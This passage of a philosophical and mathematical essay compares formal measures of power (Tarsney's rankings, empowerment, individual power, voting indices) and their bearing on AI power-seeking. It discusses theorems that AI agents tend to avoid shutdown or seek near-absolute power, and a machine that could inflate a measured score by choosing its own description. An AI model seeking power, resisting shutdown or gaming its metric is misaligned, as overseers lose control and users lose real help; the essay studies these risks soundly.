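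Tarsney's counterexample has three outcomes. An agent who goes up gets them with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). An agent who goes down can choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns the lottery for going up into the first lottery for going down. By neutrality, going up therefore gives as much power as having only that first lottery. Going down also offers the second lottery, so by strict monotonicity it gives more power than going up.

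The third outcome has the same probability in all three lotteries, so an agent's choice depends only on its utilities u₁ and u₂ for the other two outcomes. The lower lotteries have expected utilities that exceed the upper one's by (u₂ − u₁)/6 and (u₂ − u₁)/3. Agents go down if u₂ > u₁ and up if u₁ > u₂, and the two groups are equally common because the distribution treats outcomes alike. The additional lottery helps only agents who would go down anyway.

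Neutrality and strict monotonicity are still compatible, because a measure of power need not rank situations by how often agents choose them. With independent uniform utilities, the average optimal value is 1/2 for going up and 19/36, or about 0.53, for going down. On average, the agents who prefer to go down gain twice as much by it as the others would lose. Average optimal value depends on the size of these gains and losses, while Tarsney's test depends only on how many agents choose each option.

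Permuted interiority meets his test. Agents who are indifferent between the smaller menu and its relabelled copy strictly prefer the larger menu, since it surrounds the copy. So do agents with slightly different utilities, including some who like the smaller menu a little better than the copy. These agents make a preference for the larger menu more likely than the reverse. That preference still isn't certain, because an agent may have a favourite outcome that only the smaller menu makes likely.

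Relabelling also makes the ranking depend on how the modeller counts outcomes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises this problem for Turner and colleagues, whose theorems use a similar relation between sets of possible futures. One result is that most reward functions, in a sense defined by permuting rewards among states, favour avoiding shutdown, which their models often represent as a single state that the agent can't leave. Thorstad replaces this state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave, and where it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that agents tend to enter it. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what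 agents want, and the original argument about shutdown loses its support too. The objection doesn't affect plain inclusion, which never treats one outcome as a substitute for another.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own goals, not on permutations of them, so what holds for most permutations predicts little unless agents could easily have had the permuted goals. Tarsney accepts this limitation and says he has given no argument that the goals of actual AI agents will be anything close to random.

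### Why no complete ranking passes Tarsney's test

All four relations leave some menus unranked. Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable: any ranking of all menus makes a wrong prediction for some distribution of goals. His proof works for any number of outcomes from three upwards. With four, it compares these two situations:

- **Ruling out:** the agent picks one outcome to exclude, and each of the others then has probability 1/3.
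- **Boosting:** the agent picks one outcome to have probability 1/2, and each of the others has probability 1/6.

An "easy to please" agent assigns a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth. Its expected utility is 1 if it rules out the bad outcome, but only 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6 if it boosts a good one. A "hard to please" agent assigns a utility of 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other three. Its expected utility is 1/3 if it rules out a bad outcome and 1/2 if it boosts the good one.

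In one distribution that meets all of Tarsney's conditions, almost all agents are very nearly easy to please, with every outcome equally likely to be the bad one and a little probability left for all other patterns of utility. A random agent from this distribution almost certainly prefers ruling out. Another distribution also meets the conditions, but almost all of its agents are hard to please, so a random agent almost certainly prefers boosting. A complete ranking has to put one situation first or declare a tie, so it is wrong about at least one of the distributions.

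Tarsney concludes that any notion of power derived from first principles is either incomplete or doesn't predict what random agents will choose. This is not an impossibility theorem for the five requirements, because none of them requires correct predictions for every distribution of goals. Average optimal value ranks both situations once a distribution is chosen. But treating all outcomes alike doesn't determine which distribution to choose, and the choice can reverse the ranking.

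### A partial order first, numbers second

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* defines power in two layers. The first is the dominance order, which does not rank some pairs of people, such as a wealthy but housebound person and a poor but mobile one. The second consists of scalarizations, which are monotone functions from sets of possible futures to numbers. The paper counts average optimal value and empowerment among them. For perfect planners, individual power is also a monotone function of the menu.

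If one menu dominates another, no scalarization gives it a lower score. Some may give both the same score, as empowerment does when the coin toss between a and b joins the menu in the earlier example. Two scalarizations can therefore put a pair in opposite orders only if dominance leaves it unranked. This happens with Tarsney's pair:

| Measure | Ruling out | Boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |
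| Average optimal value, uniform rewards | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average optimal value, squares of uniform rewards | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Individual power, ζ = 2, outcomes as goals | −1.17 bits | 0 bits |
| Highest attainable probability, averaged over all sets of outcomes | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Tarsney mentions the last measure as a natural candidate for a complete ranking. Squaring the rewards makes high ones rarer, which turns the tie in average optimal value into a small advantage for boosting. Empowerment favours ruling out, because an observer who sees the outcome can then eliminate one of the agent's four choices with certainty. Individual power at ζ = 2 favours boosting because it gives extra weight to high probabilities.

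In its supplement, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* compares rival measures by its four conditions. It rejects average optimal value because the measure depends on a distribution of rewards and can count luck as control, giving a high score to a state in which the agent receives large rewards whatever it does. The objection about luck holds if the distribution favours some states, but if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, every agent without influence gets the same score. Empowerment meets the conditions about distributions and luck, but a loss measured in bits doesn't show how much less a person can achieve by their own standards. The dominance order meets every condition that it can express, but it doesn't assign numbers, so it can't measure how much power someone loses.

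To get such a number, the paper uses the value that a person can still guarantee according to their own utility function. It treats Heitzig and Potham's 2025 measures as possible alternatives. Using that function is reasonable when one knows it, but doing so gives up goal independence. One would expect this on Tarsney's view, since the paper gets a complete ranking by adding information about goals.

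Working with dominance first yields results that people can accept even if they disagree about reward distributions, exponents or goal families. If a proof shows that a change leaves a person with a smaller menu, no monotone measure can count the change as a gain in power.

### How often does dominance apply?

The main objection is that dominance rarely ranks real choices. Tarsney concedes this for both inclusion and interiority. Most actions close off something that another action would have left open, and one closed option is enough to prevent dominance. For example, someone who moves from a village to a city gains many possibilities but can no longer spend the evening in the village.

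The definition in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* makes the problem worse, because it never ranks two different states. Take a utility function that gives 1 for every step spent in state y and 0 for every other step, and let V be the highest discounted total an agent can get from y. An agent who starts in another state x needs at least one step to reach y, so it can get at most γV, where γ < 1 is the discount factor. So x doesn't dominate y, and by the same argument y doesn't dominate x. The paper's own results aren't affected, because they compare different degrees of outside influence in the same state. To compare different states, one can leave out the reward of the present state, as Turner and colleagues do, or consider only final outcomes, as Tarsney does.

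Tarsney answers this objection by arguing that an idealized result can still be informative. I. J. Good proved in 1966 that free information never makes an expected utility maximizer worse off, and the theorem is useful even though information is almost never free. Tarsney's reply works best when the closed options matter little to anyone. If they matter a great deal to some agents, the situation is too far from the ideal case for dominance to be a good approximation.

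The approximation is good for near-absolute power. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome for certain, so its menu contains every other menu. If an agent can instead bring about any outcome it likes with probability 0.99, its menu doesn't dominate a menu with one sure outcome, because an agent who wants only that outcome does slightly better with the sure one. But if utilities run from 0 for an agent's worst outcome to 1 for its best, every agent can get at least 0.99 from the near-absolute menu, so no other menu can be better for any agent by more than 0.01. Tarsney therefore thinks that an AI agent with a good chance of such power would be tempted by it under most goals, unless the attempt would greatly set back those goals or the agent expects to do very well without it. In a world of many rivals, where even the strongest can't get close to absolute power, he expects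 the theory to predict relatively little.

We can also rank more pairs by assuming a little about the agent's goals. For example, if we know that an agent is hard to please, boosting an outcome is better than ruling one out, whichever outcome the agent wants. Each type of utility function we exclude leaves fewer agents who might object to a ranking. If only one utility function is left, every pair can be ranked, but the ranking shows only how well that agent can do.

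## The view that there are several concepts of power

Tarsney keeps a single notion of power and accepts that it leaves many pairs of situations unranked. Another response to conflicting measures is to deny that they measure the same thing. One suitcase can be larger but lighter than another without any contradiction between the axioms for size and those for weight. If "power" also covers several quantities, two conflicting axioms may each be true of a different one.

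Ruiz-Serra and colleagues provide the most detailed support for this view, although they don't claim that there are two concepts of power. They show that empowerment and individual power measure different things, and they connect the two quantities through a third, which they call goal revelation.

### What an observer can learn about a person's goal

Suppose a person has one of N equally likely goals, and an observer watches what happens without knowing the goal. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal and the resulting sequence of states, which is the average number of bits the observer learns about the goal. It can't exceed log₂ N, and it is zero if the person would act the same way whatever the goal.

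Individual power sets a floor under goal revelation. Assume that no goal holds at the start and that no sequence of states fulfils two goals. The observer can then guess that the person was pursuing whichever goal came about. If people attain the goal they pursue with an average probability of c, this guess is right at least that often. An inequality due to Robert Fano limits the uncertainty that can remain when a guess is wrong with probability e = 1 − c. It implies that goal revelation is at least

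log₂ N − H(e, 1 − e) − e · log₂(N − 1),

provided that c is at least 1/N. Below that, the guess may be no better than chance and the floor is zero. With two goals and c = 0.9, the floor is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Without discounting and with ζ = 1, c is exactly 2^I/N, where I is individual power. A larger ζ makes 2^I/N smaller than c, so the floor is still valid but lower. In the example, it is 0.30 bits at ζ = 2.

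Empowerment is the upper limit on goal revelation. The goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so what happens can't reveal more about the goal than the actions convey. Because people also react to what has already happened, the proof uses directed information, a version of mutual information that counts only the influence of actions on later states. Empowerment is the most information that any behaviour could convey, so the person's actual behaviour can't convey more. From smallest to largest, the quantities are therefore the floor, goal revelation, the information conveyed by actual behaviour, and empowerment.

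### Four doors and seven switches

Each quantity in this chain can be large while the one below it is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this for empowerment with an example that amounts to the following. A person in a hall wants to enter one of four rooms. The hall also has a board with seven switches that control nothing. In each of three steps, the person can try a door, flip a switch or wait, and anyone who enters a room stays there. A robot decides whether the doors or the switches work.

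If only the switches work, the person can either flip one of the seven switches or leave everything as it is, which gives eight distinguishable actions at each step. Over three steps, there are 8³ = 512 possible sequences of states, or 9 bits of empowerment. If only the doors work, the person can enter one of four rooms at one of the three steps, or never enter any, which gives 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits.

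| Quantity | Question it answers | Switches work | Doors work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor from individual power | How attainable are the possible goals? | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Goal revelation | How well does what happens identify the goal? | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Information from actual behaviour | How much influence does the person's pursuit of goals generate? | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Empowerment | How much influence could the person have? | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |

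A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment therefore locks every door the person might want to use. With more switches or more steps, the board's advantage over the doors grows without limit. The result also holds if we count only final states, as in the original definition of empowerment, rather than whole sequences. The person can leave up to three switches flipped, which gives 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 possible settings, or 6 bits, compared with five final locations, or 2.32 bits, when the doors work.

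But the disagreement depends on what counts as a goal. If every final state were a goal, individual power would also be 6 bits with the switches and 2.32 with the doors. If empowerment counted only the person's final location, it would be 0 bits with the switches and 2.32 with the doors. The example is a strong reason not to give a robot a measure that counts every difference, but it is weaker evidence for two concepts of power, because the measures give the same values once they use the same list of outcomes.

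### Two buttons with their wires swapped

The second example separates goal revelation from attainment. A person has two possible goals and a button for each. Pressing a button brings about its goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a failure that looks the same whichever button was pressed. The observer learns which goal the person had (one bit) after a success and learns nothing after a failure, so revelation is 0.9 bits.

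Now suppose someone swaps the wires and the person keeps pressing the same buttons. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal whenever the wrong button works, so revelation is still 0.9 bits. But the probability of attaining the intended goal falls from 0.9 to 0, and the floor falls from 0.531 bits to 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that relabelling goals never changes revelation when all goals are equally likely. Revelation therefore can't guarantee any level of attainment. Empowerment doesn't change either, because its definition doesn't depend on which action should serve which goal.

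A person who knew about the swap would press the other button. Individual power falls here because the model of behaviour assumes that the person doesn't adapt, which is reasonable for someone who has just encountered an unfamiliar device but not for someone who has had a week to learn it. Even for a perfect planner, though, revelation can be high while attainment is low. Suppose each button attains its goal one time in ten and otherwise fails in a way that identifies the button. The observer then always learns the goal, so revelation is a full bit, but the person attains the goal only 10% of the time.

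Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using a related bound to monitor how much power the users of an AI system retain. It works even if goals overlap, and needs only two figures from the system's records: how often people attain the goal they pursue, and how many of the listed goals an average interaction fulfils. If there are ten goals, people attain theirs 80% of the time and an average interaction fulfils two, then a random goal would be fulfilled 20% of the time. The bound is

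0.8 · log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.8) = 1.2 bits.

The bound has the same weakness as revelation itself, because it can be above zero even when people never attain their goal. If an average interaction still fulfilled two other goals, for example, the bound would be 0.32 bits. Any report of the bound therefore has to include the success rate.

### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state the person has eight actions, each with its own random probabilities for five outcomes. Every outcome is a goal, and the person always takes the action most likely to achieve their goal. The chain held in all 50,000 states. The averages were 0.585 bits for empowerment, 0.497 for revelation and 0.274 for the floor.

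An observer started with log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of uncertainty about the goal. On average, 1.69 bits remained because actions had unpredictable results, and another 0.14 bits because two goals sometimes called for the same action.

| Pair of measures | Mean rank correlation | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% of environments |
| Revelation and the floor | 0.62 | 41.8% of environments |
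| Empowerment and the floor | 0.58 | not reported |

The correlations are Kendall's, which compare how two measures order each pair of states. A correlation of 0.58 means the measures agree on about 79% of pairs. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best state only 2% of the time, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the measures' agreement on it to a coin flip. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for revelation. The measures are thus similar but not interchangeable, even though neither the useless switches nor the swapped wires can occur in these environments. They agreed less when there were more actions and outcomes.

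The simulation sets ζ to 1, which makes ranking by the floor the same as ranking by individual power. But Heitzig and Potham's reliability axiom requires ζ to be above 1, so these figures don't show how closely their measure would agree with empowerment.

### Influence and prize in voting

Researchers on voting power have already been through a similar dispute. The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices satisfy different axioms about total power, and for decades people treated them as rival measures of the same thing. Napel takes the large number of voting indices as a sign that "power" has several meanings. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, identify two of them:

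- **Influence** is a voter's ability to affect whether a bill passes.
- **Prize** is the share a voter can expect of a fixed reward that the winning side divides among its members.

The notions of power as influence and power as a share of a prize fit different situations. A voter who cares about policy votes on a bill's merits, while one who wants part of a prize has to bargain for a place on the winning side. Such a bargain can't be enforced in a secret ballot, so the prize notion doesn't apply there, although a voter still has influence. A prize also goes only to the winners, whereas a law against air pollution affects everybody.

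If Felsenthal and Machover are right, the efficiency axiom, which fixes the total amount of power, holds for shares in a prize but has no basis for influence. Confusing influence with a share in a prize leads to mistakes. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover 2004) describes a four-member committee in which only three members have a vote and all three must agree. If the fourth member gets a vote and three votes are still enough, each original voter's probability of being able to swing the result rises from 1/4 to 3/8. But each original voter's share of the total influence falls from 1/3 to 1/4, and many researchers would have concluded that these voters had lost power.

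Felsenthal and Machover also describe an attempt to compromise between two notions of power. The Banzhaf index measured influence, but one of its critics had been thinking of power in terms of a prize. In 1978 the geographer R. J. Johnston responded to the critic by modifying the index so that when several voters could each bring down a winning coalition, they shared one point. Felsenthal and Machover think the modified index has no coherent justification under either notion.

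The formulas are harder to separate than the concepts. Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz, in *Power Indices*, show that the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices can both be derived as values of cooperative games, and that both are also probabilities of being decisive. To illustrate the second point, suppose that every voter says yes with the same probability p, independently of the others once p is given. A voter's probability of being decisive is the Banzhaf index if p is fixed at 1/2, and the Shapley–Shubik index if p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

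This accounts for the earlier figures for three voters. Each voter is decisive with probability p² under unanimity and 2p(1 − p) under majority rule. These probabilities are 1/4 and 1/2 if p is fixed at 1/2, and both average 1/3 if p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Distributions that favour values of p near 1/2 give results in between. With density 6p(1 − p), for example, the probabilities are 0.3 for unanimity and 0.4 for majority rule.

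Felsenthal and Machover object that a uniform p treats the voters almost as clones, and so makes an assumption about them that isn't part of the voting rule. A share of a prize and a probability of swinging a vote are also different quantities, even when the same formula gives both. Suppose a council of three decides by majority on both laws and the division of a fixed budget. A member could have a 1/2 chance of swinging a vote on a law and expect 1/3 of the budget, and both numbers would be correct.

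The prize notion is less clearly a good measure of anything. Felsenthal and Machover point out that nobody has a convincing general theory of how more than two players would bargain over a prize. They suspect that the notion may have no consistent mathematical form, which would leave influence as the only concept of power.

### Power to and power over

Political theorists more often distinguish the power to bring something about from power over other people. In 1957 Robert Dahl defined power over others as the extent to which one person can make another act differently from how they would have acted anyway. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the power to keep options off the agenda, and Steven Lukes added the power to shape what people want. Keith Dowding calls the ability to bring about outcomes "outcome power", and the ability to do so by changing other people's incentives "social power".

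In *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, Pansardi (2011) argues that power to and power over are two aspects of one concept, because what people have the power to do also depends on their social relations. In *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, Morriss accepts that people depend on each other but considers this a fact about the world, not about the concept of power, which he still takes to be the concept of an ability. On either view, a formal measure can represent much of power over others by including their actions among the outcomes. For example, an employer's power over an employee's working hours is then the power to bring about one timetable instead of another.

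*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* defines power in two ways in a similar setting. A person's power is what they can guarantee for each utility function, whatever the adviser says. The adviser's power is how far it can move the person's behaviour, and the results of that behaviour, from what they would have been without advice. Suppose a person chooses daily between a hard task, worth 1 to them, and an easy one, worth 0. Without advice, they always choose the hard task, but they follow the adviser's suggestions on 30% of days. The adviser can make them choose the easy task on those days, so its power is 0.3, and the person can guarantee an average of only 0.7. If the adviser always suggests the hard task, the person gets 1 every day but can still guarantee only 0.7.

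These two definitions are similar in that both concern how well an agent can do. The paper measures the adviser's effect by total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. This is also the largest difference in expected utility for any utility function with values between 0 and 1, so the adviser's power is the most that any agent with such a utility function could gain by steering the person away from the default. The definitions differ in whose goals count, what the other party does, and whether one subtracts what would have happened anyway.

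### One concept with open places

That comparison suggests a reply to the view that there are several concepts of power. There may be only one, which requires a speaker to specify who has the power, to do what, and by when. The philosopher Gerald MacCallum similarly argued in 1967 that disputes between "negative" and "positive" freedom are really about who is free, from what, and to do what.

This reply handles the examples with the doors and the buttons well. The person in the hall has a lot of power to change the switches and none to enter a room. The person with the swapped wires could attain either goal if they knew about the swap, so we also need to account for what the person knows. Morriss's distinction between ability and ableness accounts for circumstances as well. A pianist without a piano keeps the ability to play but isn't able to play at the moment.

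Long disagreement among theorists is weak evidence against the reply. Parietti argues in *On the Concept of Power* that political scientists and philosophers have mostly discussed how power works and have hardly tried to define it. If so, many of their disputes may not have been about the concept.

But filling in the places doesn't let us compare different kinds of power. Culp extends Dahl's definition to more complicated systems in an unfinished note, and lists among its limitations the lack of a principled way to compare power in different domains. A person may have more power than a neighbour to influence the council by Friday and less to get a loan by Christmas. Combining the two into one measure requires weights, and people who agree on how much power someone has of each kind can still disagree about the total because they weight the kinds differently.

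### A test for distinct concepts

A reasonable test for whether two sets of axioms describe different concepts has two parts. First, each set should give the right answer to some question that people have reason to ask even if they reject the axioms. Second, no added parameter should turn one measure into the other. A parameter should count only if facts about the question settle its value, as they do for a deadline or a list of outcomes. Without this restriction, any two measures would fail the second part, because changing the weight in a weighted average of their formulas turns one into the other.

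Algorithmic fairness is a good test case for this. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company that made the tool replied that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Kleinberg, who had proved the impossibility theorem for clustering, then showed with two colleagues that such criteria generally can't be met together. Alexandra Chouldechova independently proved a similar result.

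The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a share r of a group reoffends, the tool flags a share t of those who do, and a share v of its flags are correct. The flags are then rt/v of the group, of which rt(1 − v)/v are false alarms. Among people who don't reoffend, the rate of false alarms is therefore

r/(1 − r) × (1 − v)/v × t.

Suppose t and v are both 0.8 in two groups of 100 people. If 50 people reoffend in the first group, the tool flags 40 of them and 10 of the other 50, a false alarm rate of 20%. If 20 reoffend in the second group, it flags 16 of them and 4 of the other 80, a false alarm rate of 5%. Equalizing the false alarm rates requires t or v to differ between the groups, unless all of the tool's flags are correct or none are.

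Both criteria have a stable use. A judge wants to know how often a flag is correct, and a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know the risk of a false alarm. Whether the criteria pass the second part depends on what one counts as a parameter. Both concern how often the tool is wrong, but among different groups of people, so one could treat them as a single concept of error rate with the group as a parameter. Specifying the group explains why both figures can be correct, but it doesn't help a court that wants one tool to satisfy both criteria.

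The theorem alone didn't settle how many concepts of fairness there are, either. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that fairness doesn't require equal rates of false alarms. If he is right, the impossibility comes from adding a requirement that fairness never included, so it doesn't separate two kinds of fairness. Much therefore depends on the first part of the test, which a proof of incompatibility can't establish.

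### Empowerment and individual power under the test

For power, the most interesting case is what remains after we remove the differences due to goals, knowledge and time. Let every outcome be a goal, let the agent plan perfectly, and leave out discounting. Empowerment and individual power still treat unreliable options differently. There is a parameter that connects them at ζ = 1. In 1969 Robin Sibson extended Rényi's family from uncertainty to information, which leads to a capacity of order α:

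C_α = max over p(a) of α/(α − 1) · log₂ Σ (Σ p(a) · P(o | a)^α)^(1/α),

where the outer sum runs over outcomes o and the inner one over actions a. As α approaches 1, this becomes empowerment. As α goes to infinity, the inner expression approaches the highest probability that any action gives to o, and the whole becomes individual power at ζ = 1. In Tarsney's pair of situations, an agent either rules out one of four outcomes or boosts one of them to a probability of 1/2:

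| Situation | α → 1 | α = 2 | α → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling out | 0.42 bits | 0.42 bits | 0.42 bits |
| Boosting | 0.21 bits | 0.42 bits | 1 bit |

Ruling out gives more power at orders below 2, and boosting gives more above it.

The measures at the two ends of this scale have clear interpretations. At one end, empowerment is the rate at which an agent could send messages reliably if the same situation came up many times. At the other, 2^I/N is the probability that an agent with a random goal attains it in a single attempt. Order 2 is harder to interpret, so α may be little better than a weighted average of the two formulas. If so, reliable signalling and successful attainment are different concepts, each with its own use.

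Heitzig and Potham's axioms add a further difference by requiring ζ to be above 1. No value of α then gives individual power, because every order α gives 0 bits to an agent without influence, while such an agent's individual power is lower when the outcome is random than when it is fixed. But ζ can also be tied to a question. At ζ = 2, 2^I/N is the probability that an agent with a random goal would attain it in both of two independent attempts. With k outcomes and no influence, this probability is 1/k if the same outcome always occurs and 1/k² if chance picks one each time. The measure therefore reflects how dependably the agent's goal is attained, which can include luck, such as when a fixed outcome happens to match the goal.

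Lionel Penrose separated luck from influence in voting. In the European Economic Community's Council of Ministers from 1958, Luxembourg had one vote, which could never be decisive. Felsenthal and Machover note that it was still on the winning side in 32 of the 64 possible divisions. Penrose measured influence by doubling a voter's probability of success and subtracting 1, which gives Luxembourg 0. Voters rank the same on both measures, so comparing voters doesn't require choosing between success and influence. For an agent choosing between lotteries, the choice of measure can matter, as the ranking of boosting and ruling out shows.

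Distinguishing the concepts lets us report several figures for the same person without contradiction. But the designer of the robot in the hall still has to decide which figure to maximize, because the robot must choose between the doors and the switches. The distinction also doesn't remove a conflict between requirements that belong to the same use. For example, someone who wants to help or predict an agent with unknown goals has reason to treat all outcomes alike, and also to want a result that doesn't depend on how finely the model divides them. If these two requirements conflict, assigning them to separate concepts would still leave that person without a measure that meets both.

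## Whether goals can count equally under every description

No useful measure of power can treat all outcomes alike and also stay the same however finely the modeller divides them. The proof takes only a few lines when each option guarantees a single outcome.

### A proof for menus of sure outcomes

Suppose a patient can choose between a tablet and an operation. If they choose the tablet, they can pick white or yellow, but nobody cares which. A doctor can describe this choice with two outcomes or three. Suppose the doctor wants a measure of power that is neutral, strictly monotonic and invariant under choice refinement.

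Neutrality means that any two menus with n sure outcomes give the same power, which we can call f(n). Splitting one of the n outcomes into two variants produces a menu of n + 1, so invariance under choice refinement requires f(n + 1) = f(n). Strict monotonicity requires f(n + 1) > f(n), because the menu has gained a sure outcome. No measure can therefore have all three properties. Counting outcomes, as Pattanaik and Xu's axioms require, is neutral and strictly monotonic but not invariant under choice refinement.

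Writing power as f(n) assumes that outcomes the agent can't bring about make no difference. A measure that drops this assumption could score a menu by minus the number of those outcomes. Splitting the tablet wouldn't change this score, and each new option would raise it by 1. But the score would still depend on the description, because the doctor could lower it by dividing a treatment that the patient can't have into ten varieties.

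As long as the measure is neutral, it doesn't help to exempt a second colour from strict monotonicity on the grounds that it doesn't really enlarge the menu. If adding the operation to a menu with only the white tablet raises power, then f(2) is greater than f(1), and adding the yellow tablet instead must raise power by just as much. Weakening monotonicity further, to require only that new options never reduce power, makes the three properties compatible, but a free choice among a thousand outcomes then gives exactly as much power as having a single outcome.

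Full representation invariance requires more than giving up neutrality. Suppose a second patient has the same two treatments, but the pharmacy hands out white or yellow tablets at random. If the doctor leaves out the colour, both patients have the same menu, so full invariance gives them equal power. Yet the first patient can toss a coin to pick the colour, and so can do everything the second can and more. Anyone who wants full invariance must also deny that choosing the colour is a real enlargement. Giving up neutrality makes this denial at least possible, because colours no longer have to count as much as treatments.

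### One choice described in three ways

The next table gives both patients' scores. The first column of numbers leaves out the colour, so it applies to both patients. Discounting is negligible.

| Measure | Colour left out | Chance picks the colour | Patient picks the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1.585 bits |
| Individual power, ζ = 1, outcomes as goals | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1.585 bits |
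| Individual power, ζ = 2, outcomes as goals | 1 bit | 0.585 bits | 1.585 bits |
| Average optimal value, independent uniform rewards | 0.667 | 0.646 | 0.750 |

When the patient picks the colour, every score rises, as it must for neutral measures that reward additional sure outcomes. When chance picks it, the measures give different results. Empowerment is still 1 bit, because a patient who takes a tablet half the time produces an outcome with 1.5 bits of entropy, and half a bit remains once the patient's action is known. Individual power at ζ = 2 falls, because the capabilities are now 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and their squares add up to only 1.5. At ζ = 1 the sum stays at 2.

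Average optimal value falls for a different reason. If the tablet is worth t and the reward of the operation is uniform between 0 and 1, the better of the two is worth (1 + t²)/2 on average. When t is also uniform, the mean of t² is 1/3, so the average optimal value is 2/3. When t is the average of two independent uniform rewards, one for each colour, it tends to be closer to 1/2, so the mean of t² falls to 7/24 and the average optimal value falls to 31/48, or about 0.646.

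These effects grow with the number of colours. If the patient can choose among nine colours, empowerment is 3.32 bits and average optimal value is 0.91. If chance decides among the nine, individual power at ζ = 2 is 0.15 bits, little more than if the patient had no choice of treatment. The description can also change which of two patients has more power. A second patient who can choose among three treatments, each in only one colour, has more power than the first if the doctor leaves out colour. But if the first patient's tablet comes in three colours and the doctor records them, the first patient has four outcomes and therefore more power than the second.

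Choice refinement alone causes the impossibility. Noise refinement, the weak form of representation invariance, is compatible with neutrality and strict monotonicity, even for menus with unreliable options. To see this, we can again represent each lottery as a point whose coordinates are the outcomes' probabilities. For every set of outcomes, we project the menu onto the corresponding coordinates and measure the size of the projection, which is a length for one outcome, an area for two and a volume for three or more. The score is the sum of these sizes. It is neutral, and any real enlargement of the menu makes at least one projection larger.

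If chance makes the tablet white with probability r and yellow with probability 1 − r, each shadow that involved the tablet becomes two shadows, with r and 1 − r times its size. Shadows that involve both colours are flat and add nothing, because the two probabilities always rise and fall together. The total is 2 whether the doctor leaves out the colour or chance decides it, and 4.5 if the patient picks it. In the earlier example where a new coin toss left empowerment at 1 bit, this score rises from 2 to 2.375. The score has no obvious interpretation, but one measure that meets the requirements is enough to prove that they are compatible.

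### Settling on one description

The simplest way to avoid the impossibility is to hold that one description is correct, so that a measure needn't give the same result under the others.

Turner once accepted that his results depended on subjective modelling decisions, but he later rejected this. He came to hold that the model follows from how an artificial agent encodes its observations and actions, together with the dynamics of its environment. One could object that being caught by the red ghost in Pac-Man leads to 5 googolplex different final states that merely look alike to us. Turner replies that this is a factual claim about the agent's encoding and is false. If it were true, he says, agents with most reward functions would in fact head for the ghost.

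This is a good answer for predicting what an agent will do when its rewards depend on that encoding, but it makes power depend on the agent's sensors. Suppose a robot can enter one of two rooms. In the first, it can leave a box in either of two places and set a lamp to red or green. In the second, it can leave the box in any of three places. With a black-and-white camera, the robot can distinguish two endings in the first room and three in the second. With a colour camera, it can distinguish four in the first room, so the ranking reverses, although neither the rooms nor the robot's motors have changed.

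A correct encoding can also make the measure useless. A critic of Turner's results imagined a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the text of the blog, two different histories never lead to the same state, and the model becomes a tree. If every state also has the same number of branches and rewards are independent, average optimal value is equal in all states at the same stage, however different the student's circumstances. An agent that keeps a log of its actions and reads it at every step has an encoding of this kind.

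People have no designer whose specifications would list their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that human goals are few and coarse compared with the environments people live in. For example, we care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust is. This suggests using a short list of broad goals, which Heitzig and Potham can do because they apply neutrality to goals instead of outcomes. If the goals are "tablet" and "operation", the patient can attain either for certain and has 1 bit of individual power in every column of the table. Individual power then stays the same under both kinds of refinement of the outcomes.

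The problem returns if someone splits a goal, as Heitzig and Potham concede in an appendix. The remedy they consider there, making every state a goal, gives the recursion

2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ Σ Pr(s′)^ζ · 2^I(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states and Pr(s′) is the probability of reaching s′ for a person who is trying to. The 1 stands for the present state, which is itself an attained goal. With γ close to 1, the choice between tablet and operation gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, or 1.585 bits, and recording a free choice of colour gives 4, or 2 bits. But recording the walk to the pharmacy as a separate step gives 4 as well. Removing the list of goals has therefore made the score depend on how finely the modeller divides time, too.

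A machine that both maximizes the score and helps to choose the description could raise the patient's measured power from 1 bit to 1.585 bits by recording the colour of the tablets, without doing anything for the patient. Heitzig and Potham warn of a similar danger when they ask others to attack their proposal. They worry that the choice of goals and of the model's level of detail could lead to convenient but inaccurate models, and so to "wishful thinking". Fixing the description in advance and keeping the machine from changing it removes this incentive, but whoever fixes the description still has to defend the choice.

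### Sharing out weight among the variants

Another option is to keep the detailed list but give its items different weights. If the tablet has weight 1 and comes in two colours, each colour could get a weight of 1/2. To calculate individual power, one would multiply each term in the sum by its goal's weight. When the patient picks the colour, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2, which gives 1 bit, the same as when the doctor leaves the colour out.

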